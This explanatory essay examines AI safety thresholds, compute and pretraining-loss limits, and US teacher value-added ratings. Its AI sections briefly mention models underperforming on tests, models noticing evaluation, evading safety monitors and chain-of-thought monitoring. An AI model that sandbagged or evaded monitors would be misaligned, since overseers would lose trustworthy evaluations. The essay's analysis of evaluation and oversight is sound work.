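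Precautionary safety measures can restrict harmless uses. Anthropic acknowledged in September that the filters on Claude Fable 5.1 would block some harmless requests, and it gives only vetted users the version with looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. A capability test also protects people only as well as the measures it triggers, and improving the VCT would not fix gaps in those measures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not cover its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026.

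The argument from precaution is weakest where safeguards are most expensive. Filters slow a business down a little, while halting development could make a company lose its position. Once a test that could force a halt has saturated, the people who would bear that loss decide whether the threshold has been crossed, and they can also rewrite it. Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on a model that seems dangerous even if it hasn't crossed one. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly decided well so far, but that commitments are worth little if companies keep them only when they still agree with them.

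Some revisions improve a threshold. METR had objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing every researcher, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has covered this case. A model meets the new threshold if it can substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the pace it would have without AI's help, and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase. This fits the danger better than a test of entry-level work does, but a benchmark score can't directly show whether the threshold has been met.

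### The frameworks in late 2026

By September 2026 Anthropic had replaced its earlier biology thresholds with two called CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and Anthropic treats its leading models as having reached it. A model reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to make new weapons. Anthropic judges that its models have not reached CB-2.

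The evidence on CB-2 now comes largely from exercises with experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the latest results, from November. Graders estimated that teams using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without it, compared with 8.4 days for teams using Opus 5.5. But no team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new. Mowshowitz agreed that CB-2 had not been reached, but wanted to know what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. Unless that result is stated, the exercise can inform a decision about safety measures but can't serve as a trigger for them.

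Judgement has recently favoured the stricter answer on AI research. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold, and Cotra read METR's wider assessment of Anthropic as showing that they had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". The threshold was two, and the figures were too uncertain to settle whether the models had crossed it.

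On 9 November Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it expressed some uncertainty. The next day the company told investors in a stock-market filing that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the filing relied on what Anthropic expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Acting on a forecast lets a company respond earlier, since benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic has not said which models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

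The policy lists what should follow, including complete logs of important development work, ambitious security projects and more thorough checks of how models behave. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic has declined to follow on its own.

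In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legally mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and independent evaluators who work inside the companies. The evaluators would face the same shortage of hard tests as the companies, but they would have no commercial interest in releasing the model.

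## Training compute and pretraining loss as limits on AI development

Companies write the thresholds in their own safety frameworks and can change them, but they can't change the thresholds in two laws, one in the European Union and one in California. Both laws set thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than for test scores. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested using pretraining loss as part of a limit that the leading companies would agree not to cross. Neither training compute nor pretraining loss directly measures what a finished model can do, so a limit based on either one needs evidence that that quantity tracks capability.

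### Operations as a legal threshold

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token of training text (a word or piece of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations. That is just below 10^25, the threshold above which the EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities".

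A developer whose model exceeds this threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and can argue that the model is an exception. If the argument fails, the model is classified as a systemic risk. The developer must then test it, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a report with each new model of that size and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Both laws count the compute used in later stages of training as well as the first.

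The EU AI Act's recitals, which explain its reasoning, describe training compute as one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities. Compute also has practical advantages over a test score. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. It doesn't depend on the scaffold or the testers' effort, a model can't lower it by underperforming, and it has no ceiling.

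A rough approximation may be good enough for the EU, which uses the threshold to decide which models to examine more closely. If a harmless model exceeds it, the developer has to do some testing and paperwork. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. SB 53 has no similar provision, although a state agency reviews its definitions every year and can recommend changes.

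However, the relation between compute and capability is changing. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a forum post on the disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), many took considerably less, and the figure includes reinforcement learning. SB 53 doesn't require a report for a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable it is. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so many of the same models may still be above it. Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, and one reply to the post pointed out that the strongest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations.

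*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that outside estimates of the compute behind leading models had been far too high, because better training methods had contributed more than extra compute. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A capability that took 10^26 operations when SB 53 became law would take 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. The law's threshold would still be used for its original purpose, but the evidence supporting that use would be out of date. backslashN saw a similar problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train a dangerous model.

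### Benchmarks and the EU's list of capabilities

The EU Act lets the Commission consider benchmark results and other criteria, as well as compute, when it decides whether a model poses a systemic risk. A Code of Practice that accompanies the Act lists 13 capabilities and nine tendencies that developers should evaluate, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks and the tendency to seek power.

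In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how much of this list existing benchmarks cover. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label each of the 194,955 questions in six benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies it tests. The model found 31 questions on offensive hacking, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and five on autonomy. It found none on evading human oversight, on self-replication or self-improvement, or on automated AI research. More than 100,000 questions counted as tests of hallucination, mostly because any wrong answer to a factual question in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, counted as a hallucination.

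The finding of zero applies to those three capabilities, which are central to fears that people will lose control of AI. For the broader risk of "loss of control", Prandi and colleagues counted 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total. But 813 of these are labeled as misalignment with human values, and most of those test whether a model knows the ethical theories in a philosophy exam.

The gap is also narrower than the totals suggest. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks because they considered them less relevant to safety, although programming ability is part of automated AI research. Their survey of what companies report includes SWE-bench and tests from SecureBio, the organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, but neither is among the six. They also excluded the confidential evaluations that companies commission from groups such as METR, because outsiders can't use them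 to hold anyone to account.

The study counts 115,700 questions in MMLU, but the test used to score models has about 14,000. The larger number matches the sum of the test questions, the practice questions and 99,842 training questions from other sources. The inflated total distorts the study's percentages but not its findings of zero relevant questions, since a larger pool offers more chances to find one.

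Experts annotated 597 questions to check the labels, and Gemini agreed with them well on capabilities (a kappa of 0.75). Gemini found only five questions on autonomy in the whole collection, so the sample probably contained none. The check therefore provides little evidence about whether Gemini can recognise the rarest categories. The zeros are still believable, because a multiple-choice question about history or chemistry can't show whether a model would hide its actions from a supervisor.

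Prandi and colleagues reported zero coverage in their own collection of benchmarks, but *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) overstated this as zero coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus". The original study supports the narrower conclusion that a regulator could not use these six benchmarks to decide whether a model poses the most serious risks on the EU's list. This limitation makes training compute easier to defend as a first filter, even though compute is a poor measure of any particular capability.

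### What pretraining loss measures

Two developers can use the same amount of compute and get very different models. Pretraining loss reflects what that compute produced. For this reason, one METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered it a much better basis for limits than compute alone.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The result is called a base model. In post-training, reinforcement learning and other methods teach it to follow instructions, write working code and reason through problems. Pretraining loss measures how well the base model predicts text that it hasn't trained on:

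L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(next token)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds 0.105 to the sum, and one given 0.1 adds 2.303, so lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is e^L, so a loss of 0.904 is a perplexity of about 2.47. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.47 equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes its figures as "log-perplexity", which is another name for L.

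A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a program can store a predictable token in fewer bits. Dividing the loss L by ln 2 gives the bits needed per token. At a loss of 0.904 that is 1.30 bits, so a million tokens would fit into about 163 kilobytes. At a loss of 0.76, they would fit into about 137 kilobytes.

Developers use loss to plan expensive training runs. They train a series of small models, plot how the loss falls as compute rises, and extend the curve to predict the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Base models of different sizes that reach the same loss tend to do about equally well on other tests if they share training data, architecture and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens).

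Those conditions are easiest to meet within one company's development programme. Even then, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment can completely change how performance on a task improves with scale. The evidence supports using loss to compare related base models, but a limit on AI development would require using it to compare different companies' models and to judge whether finished systems are too capable.

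### Pachocki's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a compressor on a very large amount of data. He thinks surprising new capabilities emerge mainly from progress in compression, so a measure based on perplexity could serve as a shared benchmark for general intelligence.

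He supported this with OpenAI's own figures. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. He doesn't know what they will be, and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He also expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable, and models to notice more often that they are being tested.

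Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or program reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He leaves the companies to agree on both the first limit and the milestone.

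The first limit could become relevant soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. By their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take two years and nine months at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one.

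The new rate depends on a few recent models, and OpenAI admits that its test data, taken from its own codebase, is small. Toby Ord suspected that the sudden bend in the curve was a measurement artefact, partly because recent models train more heavily on code. Mowshowitz doubted this but suggested that OpenAI might not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. That tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and cuts text into fewer pieces, which raises the loss per token, so an uncorrected switch would have hidden some earlier progress.

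*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged with his proposal, then adds others. The first is that loss per token is hard to compare between companies, because their tokenizers differ. Suppose two companies' models each have a total loss of 1,200 on the same passage. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, the losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. The second model would appear to be close to Pachocki's 0.70, though it predicts the text no better than the first. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) warns that a naive rule would disadvantage Anthropic in this way, because its tokenizer uses many more tokens per word. OpenAI's staff replied that this is easy to adjust for. They are right, because dividing the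 total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes most of the problem, and an outside organisation could supply the same test text to every company.

The second difficulty Pachocki raised is that loss isn't tied to evaluations that people can act on. A loss of 0.70 doesn't correspond to any particular danger, whereas a virology test is at least about virology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A related difficulty is that the lowest achievable loss is unknown. Loss must stop falling at some point because some of what people write is unpredictable, but nobody can tell how much further it can fall. The debate came to centre on the remaining difficulty, that loss doesn't capture progress made after pretraining.

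### Equal losses, unequal models

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. But Kaplan saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises three. Loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can alter it by changing how they train a model or format the test. And a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make progress.

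For the first drawback, Kaplan used OpenAI's losses and the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Faisal and oaoage report these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |

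A pretraining loss limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the company's progress in that period came from work done after pretraining.

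According to Faisal, Kaplan concluded that a model's loss usually gives a lower bound on its capabilities, but not an upper bound. A low loss is evidence that a model is strong, but a high loss can't show that it is weak. A limit on loss depends on inferring weakness from high loss, because it treats every model whose loss is above the threshold as acceptable.

The comparison relies on benchmarks, which favour models trained with reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers to most benchmark tasks. Some of o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o may therefore reflect practice on test-like problems, and o3 may have improved less at work that requires judgement. But OpenAI's reasoning models also made obvious gains in mathematics and programming, so the lead can't all be an artefact of the benchmarks.

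An extreme case from Larsen and colleagues shows the second drawback. A model that never uses the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing it. Because −ln 0 is infinite, the model's loss is infinite too, though the model could still be extremely capable. A developer could also raise the loss by a finite amount. Suppose a base model has a loss of 0.70, and its developer makes it assign a probability of one in a billion to every token with a Z in it. If one test token in a hundred contains a Z, the measured loss is 0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 20.7, or about 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's.

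Anyone who looked at the model's output would notice the missing letter. Larsen and colleagues worry more about subtle versions, and about changes a company might make for good reasons, such as changing its tokenizer or training a model to predict several tokens at once. They think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Davidmanheim still considered a base model's loss harder to manipulate than most alternatives, unless a developer sabotages the result on a known dataset.

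Developers had little reason to distort pretraining loss while it was a research tool, because they would have misled only their own staff. When they publish benchmark scores in a launch announcement, they are tempted to make a model look stronger than it is. A limit on loss would reward making it look weaker, so the checks that developers use against inflated scores would not help.

### How much a limit would slow progress

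*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates how fast companies' models would keep improving if the companies froze pretraining at its current level. Ivanov used open-weight models, which anyone can download, and so could measure every base model's loss on the same recent text, with a correction for different tokenizers.

The sample contained 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its own release date. The release date captures improvement that better pretraining doesn't explain. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved overall (interval 35% to 75%).

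At that rate, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a limit, with an interval of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov found similar results when measuring loss on code, web pages and other text, which is some evidence that OpenAI's curve doesn't reflect only a greater focus on code.

Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, but warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' closed models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, came out 11 months apart with almost the same loss, yet o3 scored 22 points higher on the AECI. This gain, made when reasoning models were new, is far more than 6.9 points a year, though the AECI and ECI may not have identical scales.

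The sample also comes from a period with no limit on pretraining. If companies could no longer improve pretraining, they would move researchers and computing power into post-training, which could speed up post-training progress. Or post-training might have diminishing returns without better base models, in which case overall progress would slow by more than half. Data on past models can't show which effect would be larger.

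### Disputes about the measure and disputes about the policy

Larsen, Lifland and Westover, who work at the AI Futures Project, accept most of these objections but still favour a limit. They consider a simple version, in which companies agree not to train models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. Loss doesn't capture post-training, but they think this makes the proposal incomplete rather than harmful, since developers could add other limits later. They also think obvious cheating would probably be discovered, and the companies could then tighten the standard. They don't expect a limit on loss to be sufficient for long, because today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

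Larsen and colleagues take more seriously what they call an overhang. Under a limit, companies would keep discovering better training methods that they weren't allowed to use in their largest models. If someone stole these methods, or a company abandoned the limit, capabilities could jump. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes a similar worry to Anthropic. Larsen and colleagues reply that the delay is still worthwhile unless the harm from the later jump outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and that the jump may never come if companies lift the limit gradually. They would prefer to restrict research on training methods as well.

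Some of these objections are about measurement and would disappear if the measure were perfect. They include the problems with tokenizers and gaming, and the omission of gains from reinforcement learning. More data could settle much of this part of the dispute. For example, leading companies could repeat Ivanov's analysis on their own models and publish the result.

A limit on any accurate measure of capability would still leave companies with an overhang of unused discoveries, so disagreements about the overhang are about policy, as are disagreements about whether halving the speed of progress is too much or too little. Larsen and colleagues also treat two of Pachocki's difficulties, the unknown floor and the lack of a link to particular dangers, as questions about when to slow down. These difficulties don't trouble them because they believe that AI security and alignment already give enough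 reason to slow down. Someone who first wants evidence of a specific danger will find the same gaps much more serious.

Kaplan's third drawback, the push towards reinforcement learning, depends on a fault in the measure. Developers would shift their efforts because loss leaves out part of the capability that the limit is supposed to control. Messick called this fault construct underrepresentation, and on his account the resulting harm counts against the validity of using loss as a limit. The loss curves do not show whether more reinforcement learning would make models more dangerous.

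Faisal's headline, which has Anthropic saying that the limit "won't work", overstates the disagreement between the two companies. Pachocki had asked for other measurements alongside perplexity, and Kaplan says that "a complete pacing regime would need to mitigate" the drawbacks. Faisal reports that Kaplan wants three measures: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the results. These measures reflect the dangers more directly than loss does, but they are harder to make. Anthropic and METR have already struggled to determine whether AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's research.

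Other critics would avoid measuring capability at all. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, preferred a cap on the compute that companies may use, and then mandatory delays before they deploy new models. Stein-Perlman also questioned the other half of Pachocki's proposal, the milestone that would allow companies to continue. Loss can show when a base model has reached a limit, but nobody yet has a test that could provide strong evidence that going beyond the limit is safe.

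## Student test scores used to judge teachers

Nobody has yet tried a limit on pretraining loss, so its effects can only be predicted. American schools provide an older case, in which officials gave a measure a new use and researchers had years to study the results. Between 2009 and 2017, 44 states and the District of Columbia overhauled their teacher evaluations, and most began to rate teachers partly by their pupils' scores on state achievement tests, which were designed to show what pupils know.

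### From pupils' scores to teachers' ratings

A state achievement test samples what the state expects its schools to teach. Texas introduced the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) in 1990 to measure pupils' command of the required curriculum (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, 2000). To support the claim that scores measure this, a test maker compares the questions with the curriculum and checks that pupils would score about the same on a different set of questions. Neither check shows whether a pupil learned the material from this year's teacher, an earlier teacher, a tutor or a parent.

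Reformers had reason to criticize the old way of evaluating teachers, because principals seldom observed lessons and nearly every teacher received a satisfactory rating, according to *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023). Meanwhile, the statistician William Sanders had begun to estimate how much individual teachers raised test scores. The National Academies' *Getting Value Out of Value-Added* (2010) reports that these estimates predicted students' results at least two years later. In 1997 Sanders and colleagues claimed that teachers were the most important source of variation in student achievement.

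The Obama administration then offered states $4.35 billion in competitive grants during a recession. The scoring for these grants, called Race to the Top, favoured states that evaluated teachers partly by their pupils' results. States that committed to reforming teacher evaluation could also get waivers from the No Child Left Behind Act, which required them to bring every pupil up to proficiency by 2014. Federal pressure wasn't the only cause. Bleiberg and Harbatkin (2018), in *Teacher Evaluation Reform*, found that the most consistent predictor of whether a state adopted the reforms was whether a large school district had already done so.

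Judging teachers by student test scores was a new use of the tests, and it required evidence linking a student's score to the work of one teacher. Supporters expected a statistical method called the value-added model to make that link.

### A class of 25

A value-added model predicts each pupil's score from earlier scores and, in some versions, from background facts such as disability or family income. It then credits the teacher with the average difference between the class's actual and predicted scores:

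teacher's estimate = (1/n) Σ (actual score − predicted score)

Suppose scores across the state have a standard deviation of 1, and the model predicts that a class of 25 pupils will average 0.10 below the state mean. If the class actually averages 0.02 above it, the teacher's estimated value-added is the difference, 0.12.

Pupils also score above or below their predictions for reasons unrelated to the teacher, such as lucky guesses or illness. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, the average for 25 pupils has a standard error of 0.6/√25, or 0.12. The teacher's estimate is the same size, so it could easily be due to chance.

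The share of variation in teachers' estimates that comes from noise depends on how much teachers really differ. If their true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.12, the estimates have a variance of 0.15² + 0.12² = 0.0369, and noise makes up 39% of it. Three years of data, or 75 pupils, would reduce that share to about 18%. But some luck affects the whole class at once, as when building work outside disturbs everyone during the test. If such events add a standard deviation of 0.08, noise makes up 48% of the variance after one year.

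In *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, Schochet and Chiang calculated how often such noise would make ratings wrong in the upper elementary grades. Comparisons of a teacher with the average would be wrong about 35% of the time with one year of data and 25% with three. The overall false positive and false negative rates were lower, at about 20% and 10%.

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers with a value-added model from the software company SAS, dividing each teacher's estimate by its standard error to get an index. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas lists the rating categories. An index from −1 up to 1 meant "no detectable difference" from average growth, from 1 up to 2 meant "above", and 2 or more meant "well above", with similar categories below the average.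 The teacher in the example has an index of 0.12/0.12 = 1 and counts as "above". A teacher who is exactly average has about a 32% chance of landing outside the middle category.

Dividing by the standard error also mixes the size of a teacher's effect with the district's certainty about it. Suppose two teachers both have an estimate of −0.15. The first has data from one class of 25, which gives an index of −1.25 and a rating of "below". The second has data from three such classes, which lowers the standard error to 0.07 and the index to about −2.2. That teacher is rated "well below" only because the district has more data.

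### Luck, sorting and later earnings

More data reduces the noise in the estimate of a teacher's effect on scores, but not the bias. Principals don't assign pupils to classes at random, and if one teacher regularly gets children who are likely to improve for reasons the model omits, that teacher's estimate will be too high every year.

In *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010), the economist Jesse Rothstein tested three common value-added models, which estimate teachers' effects from their pupils' test scores. Using data from North Carolina, he estimated fifth-grade teachers' effects on their pupils' fourth-grade gains. The teachers couldn't have influenced those earlier gains, but the models showed large effects. Rothstein also found that teachers' estimated effects faded quickly and were at best weakly related to their long-run effects.

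The backwards test can reveal that a school sorts pupils, but sorting doesn't necessarily bias value-added scores. Suppose a school puts the pupils who improved most in fourth grade into one fifth-grade class. The model run backwards attributes that improvement to their new teacher. The model run forwards already includes each pupil's fourth-grade score, so it may predict their fifth-grade scores correctly and give the teacher no unearned credit. *Assessing the "Rothstein Falsification Test"*, a published reply, reports that the test produces large, implausible effects even when pupils are randomly assigned. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, went too far when it wrote that the backwards result "can only mean" that value-added scores reflect something other than teachers' effectiveness.

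The best evidence in favour of value-added came from adult outcomes. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2014) linked one district's school records to tax records for more than a million children. Pupils whose primary school teachers had high value-added were more likely to attend college, earned more and were less likely to have children as teenagers. An earlier version, *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers* (2011), estimated that having a teacher one standard deviation better for a single grade raised earnings at age 28 by about 1%. Replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise a class's lifetime income by about $250,000 in present value, or $10,000 for each of 25 pupils.

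In a companion paper, the three economists checked whether sorting could explain such results by looking at how scores changed when teachers joined or left a school. If the average score for a whole grade rises when a teacher with a high estimate arrives, the way the school divides pupils among classes can't be the reason. The changes in scores closely matched what the estimates predicted. Rothstein disputed this test in 2014, and Chetty and colleagues published a response.

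This evidence makes it hard to argue that value-added scores reflect only noise or only how students are sorted among teachers. A test of teaching ought to predict outcomes like college attendance and earnings. But scores can predict these outcomes across a million children and still often be wrong about individual teachers, and a district has to judge individuals when it decides whom to dismiss.

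The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) warned about that step. According to the statement, most studies attribute between 1% and 14% of the variation in test scores to teachers. This is compatible with the earnings results, since the standard deviation of 0.15 in the example amounts to 2.25% of the variation, and a small share can still matter over a lifetime. The association also reported that in the few studies that had assigned teachers to classes at random, a teacher's earlier value-added score predicted the new class's gains, but the correlation was generally below 0.5. A correlation this low is partly to be expected, because in the example even an unbiased estimate from one class would correlate only 0.61 with the next class's result, or 0.52 with the shared luck included.

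The association's most important objection was that all these studies had taken place where value-added scores had low stakes. It saw no guarantee that the same relationships would hold once pay and jobs depended on the scores. Teachers might spend more time on test preparation, or avoid schools where good scores seemed harder to get. The following year, the American Educational Research Association issued its own warning about the models' limitations (AERA, 2015).

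### Gains that other tests don't show

Education researchers had already seen that high stakes can distort test scores, as Campbell's law describes. Daniel Koretz and three colleagues, including Lorrie Shepard, studied a large, poor urban school district that agreed to take part if they did not name it. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) reported the first results, for third grade.

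The district switched commercial multiple-choice tests after 1986. Both tests reported scores as grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the national average for the spring of third grade and 0.1 is one month of schooling. In 1986 the median school scored 4.25 in mathematics on the old test. The median fell to 3.7 when the district introduced the new test and rose to about 4.3 by 1990, so parents could reasonably have thought that the schools had recovered.

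In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again, to 840 pupils in 36 schools. It now served as an audit measure, a second test of the same construct that nobody has reason to train for. The median school scored 3.83, about four months below its result in 1986. After the researchers adjusted for the tests' different norms, the median school's score was about six months lower on the old test than on the new one.

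Pupils might have tried less hard on a test that didn't count, so the researchers gave another group a second version of the district's current test, also without stakes. Its results were within a month of schooling of the official ones, so lack of effort could not explain the gap. Because lessons might also have moved away from topics on the old test, the researchers wrote a new test with the same content as the current one but different kinds of questions, and used two other districts to put it on the same scale. Pupils scored 15 percentile points lower on it in mathematics and 7 lower in reading, which showed that they knew less of the subject than their official scores implied.

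The pattern wasn't uniform, since in reading the median school did about equally well on the old and current tests in 1990. The results were also preliminary and covered only one grade in one district.

Klein and colleagues found a similar gap across a whole state. They checked scores on Texas's own test against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples schools and carries no rewards or penalties. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, not much different from the national trend. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas's gains on NAEP were large and well above the national average, but its gains on the state test were larger.

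Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects that scores should rise more on a test that matches the state's curriculum than on a general one. That is a fair reply if the claim is only that pupils learned more of the Texas curriculum, but a claim that they read better should hold on other reading tests too. Kentucky provides a stricter comparison because the state designed its test partly around NAEP's framework. *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) compares the large gains on that test with the state's NAEP results. Fourth-grade reading scores rose on the state test from 1992 to 1994 with no matching rise on NAEP, and mathematics gains on NAEP were about a quarter as large as those on the state test.

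Researchers call a rise in test scores without a matching gain in learning score inflation, and it can distort value-added estimates for more than one teacher. Suppose a fourth-grade teacher drills pupils in the test's usual question types and raises their scores by 0.2 without teaching them more mathematics. That teacher's estimate rises by 0.2. If the model raises a pupil's predicted score by 0.8 for every point on last year's test, the predictions for the fifth-grade teacher's pupils will be 0.16 too high. Unless the drilling also helps on the fifth-grade test, an average fifth-grade teacher will get an estimate of −0.16. With a standard error of 0.12, that estimate leads to a "below" rating under Houston's rules.

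### Did the reforms help pupils?

States introduced their new systems in different years, so Bleiberg and colleagues could measure the effect by comparing how achievement changed over the same period in states that had introduced reforms and states that had not yet done so. They used district scores from 2009 to 2018, placed on a common scale with the help of NAEP, and repeated the main analysis on NAEP scores.

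On average, the reforms had no detectable effect. The estimates rule out gains of 0.015 standard deviations or more in mathematics and 0.009 or more in English, as well as increases of one percentage point or more in high school graduation or college enrolment. Simulations had predicted gains of 0.01 to 0.02 standard deviations if districts dismissed the 10% to 20% of new teachers with the lowest value-added scores. The estimates exclude that whole range in English and its upper half in mathematics. Evaluation systems cost schools roughly $2 billion a year.

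But districts did not carry out the policy that had been simulated. Fewer than 1% of teachers nationally received an unsatisfactory rating under the new systems, and formal dismissals for poor performance were rare. The reforms also reduced teachers' job satisfaction and sense of security without raising their pay to compensate. The study is strong evidence against the reforms as states enacted them, but it can't show what would have happened if districts had acted on the scores more often.

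Washington, DC, did act on its teacher ratings. It dismissed many low-rated teachers, paid large bonuses to high-rated ones and sent expert teachers to observe lessons. Several studies found that teaching there improved. Since the city made these changes together, the improvement doesn't show how much the test scores contributed. In Cincinnati, observation and feedback from experienced teachers raised mathematics achievement, so part of Washington's improvement may have come from the classroom observations.

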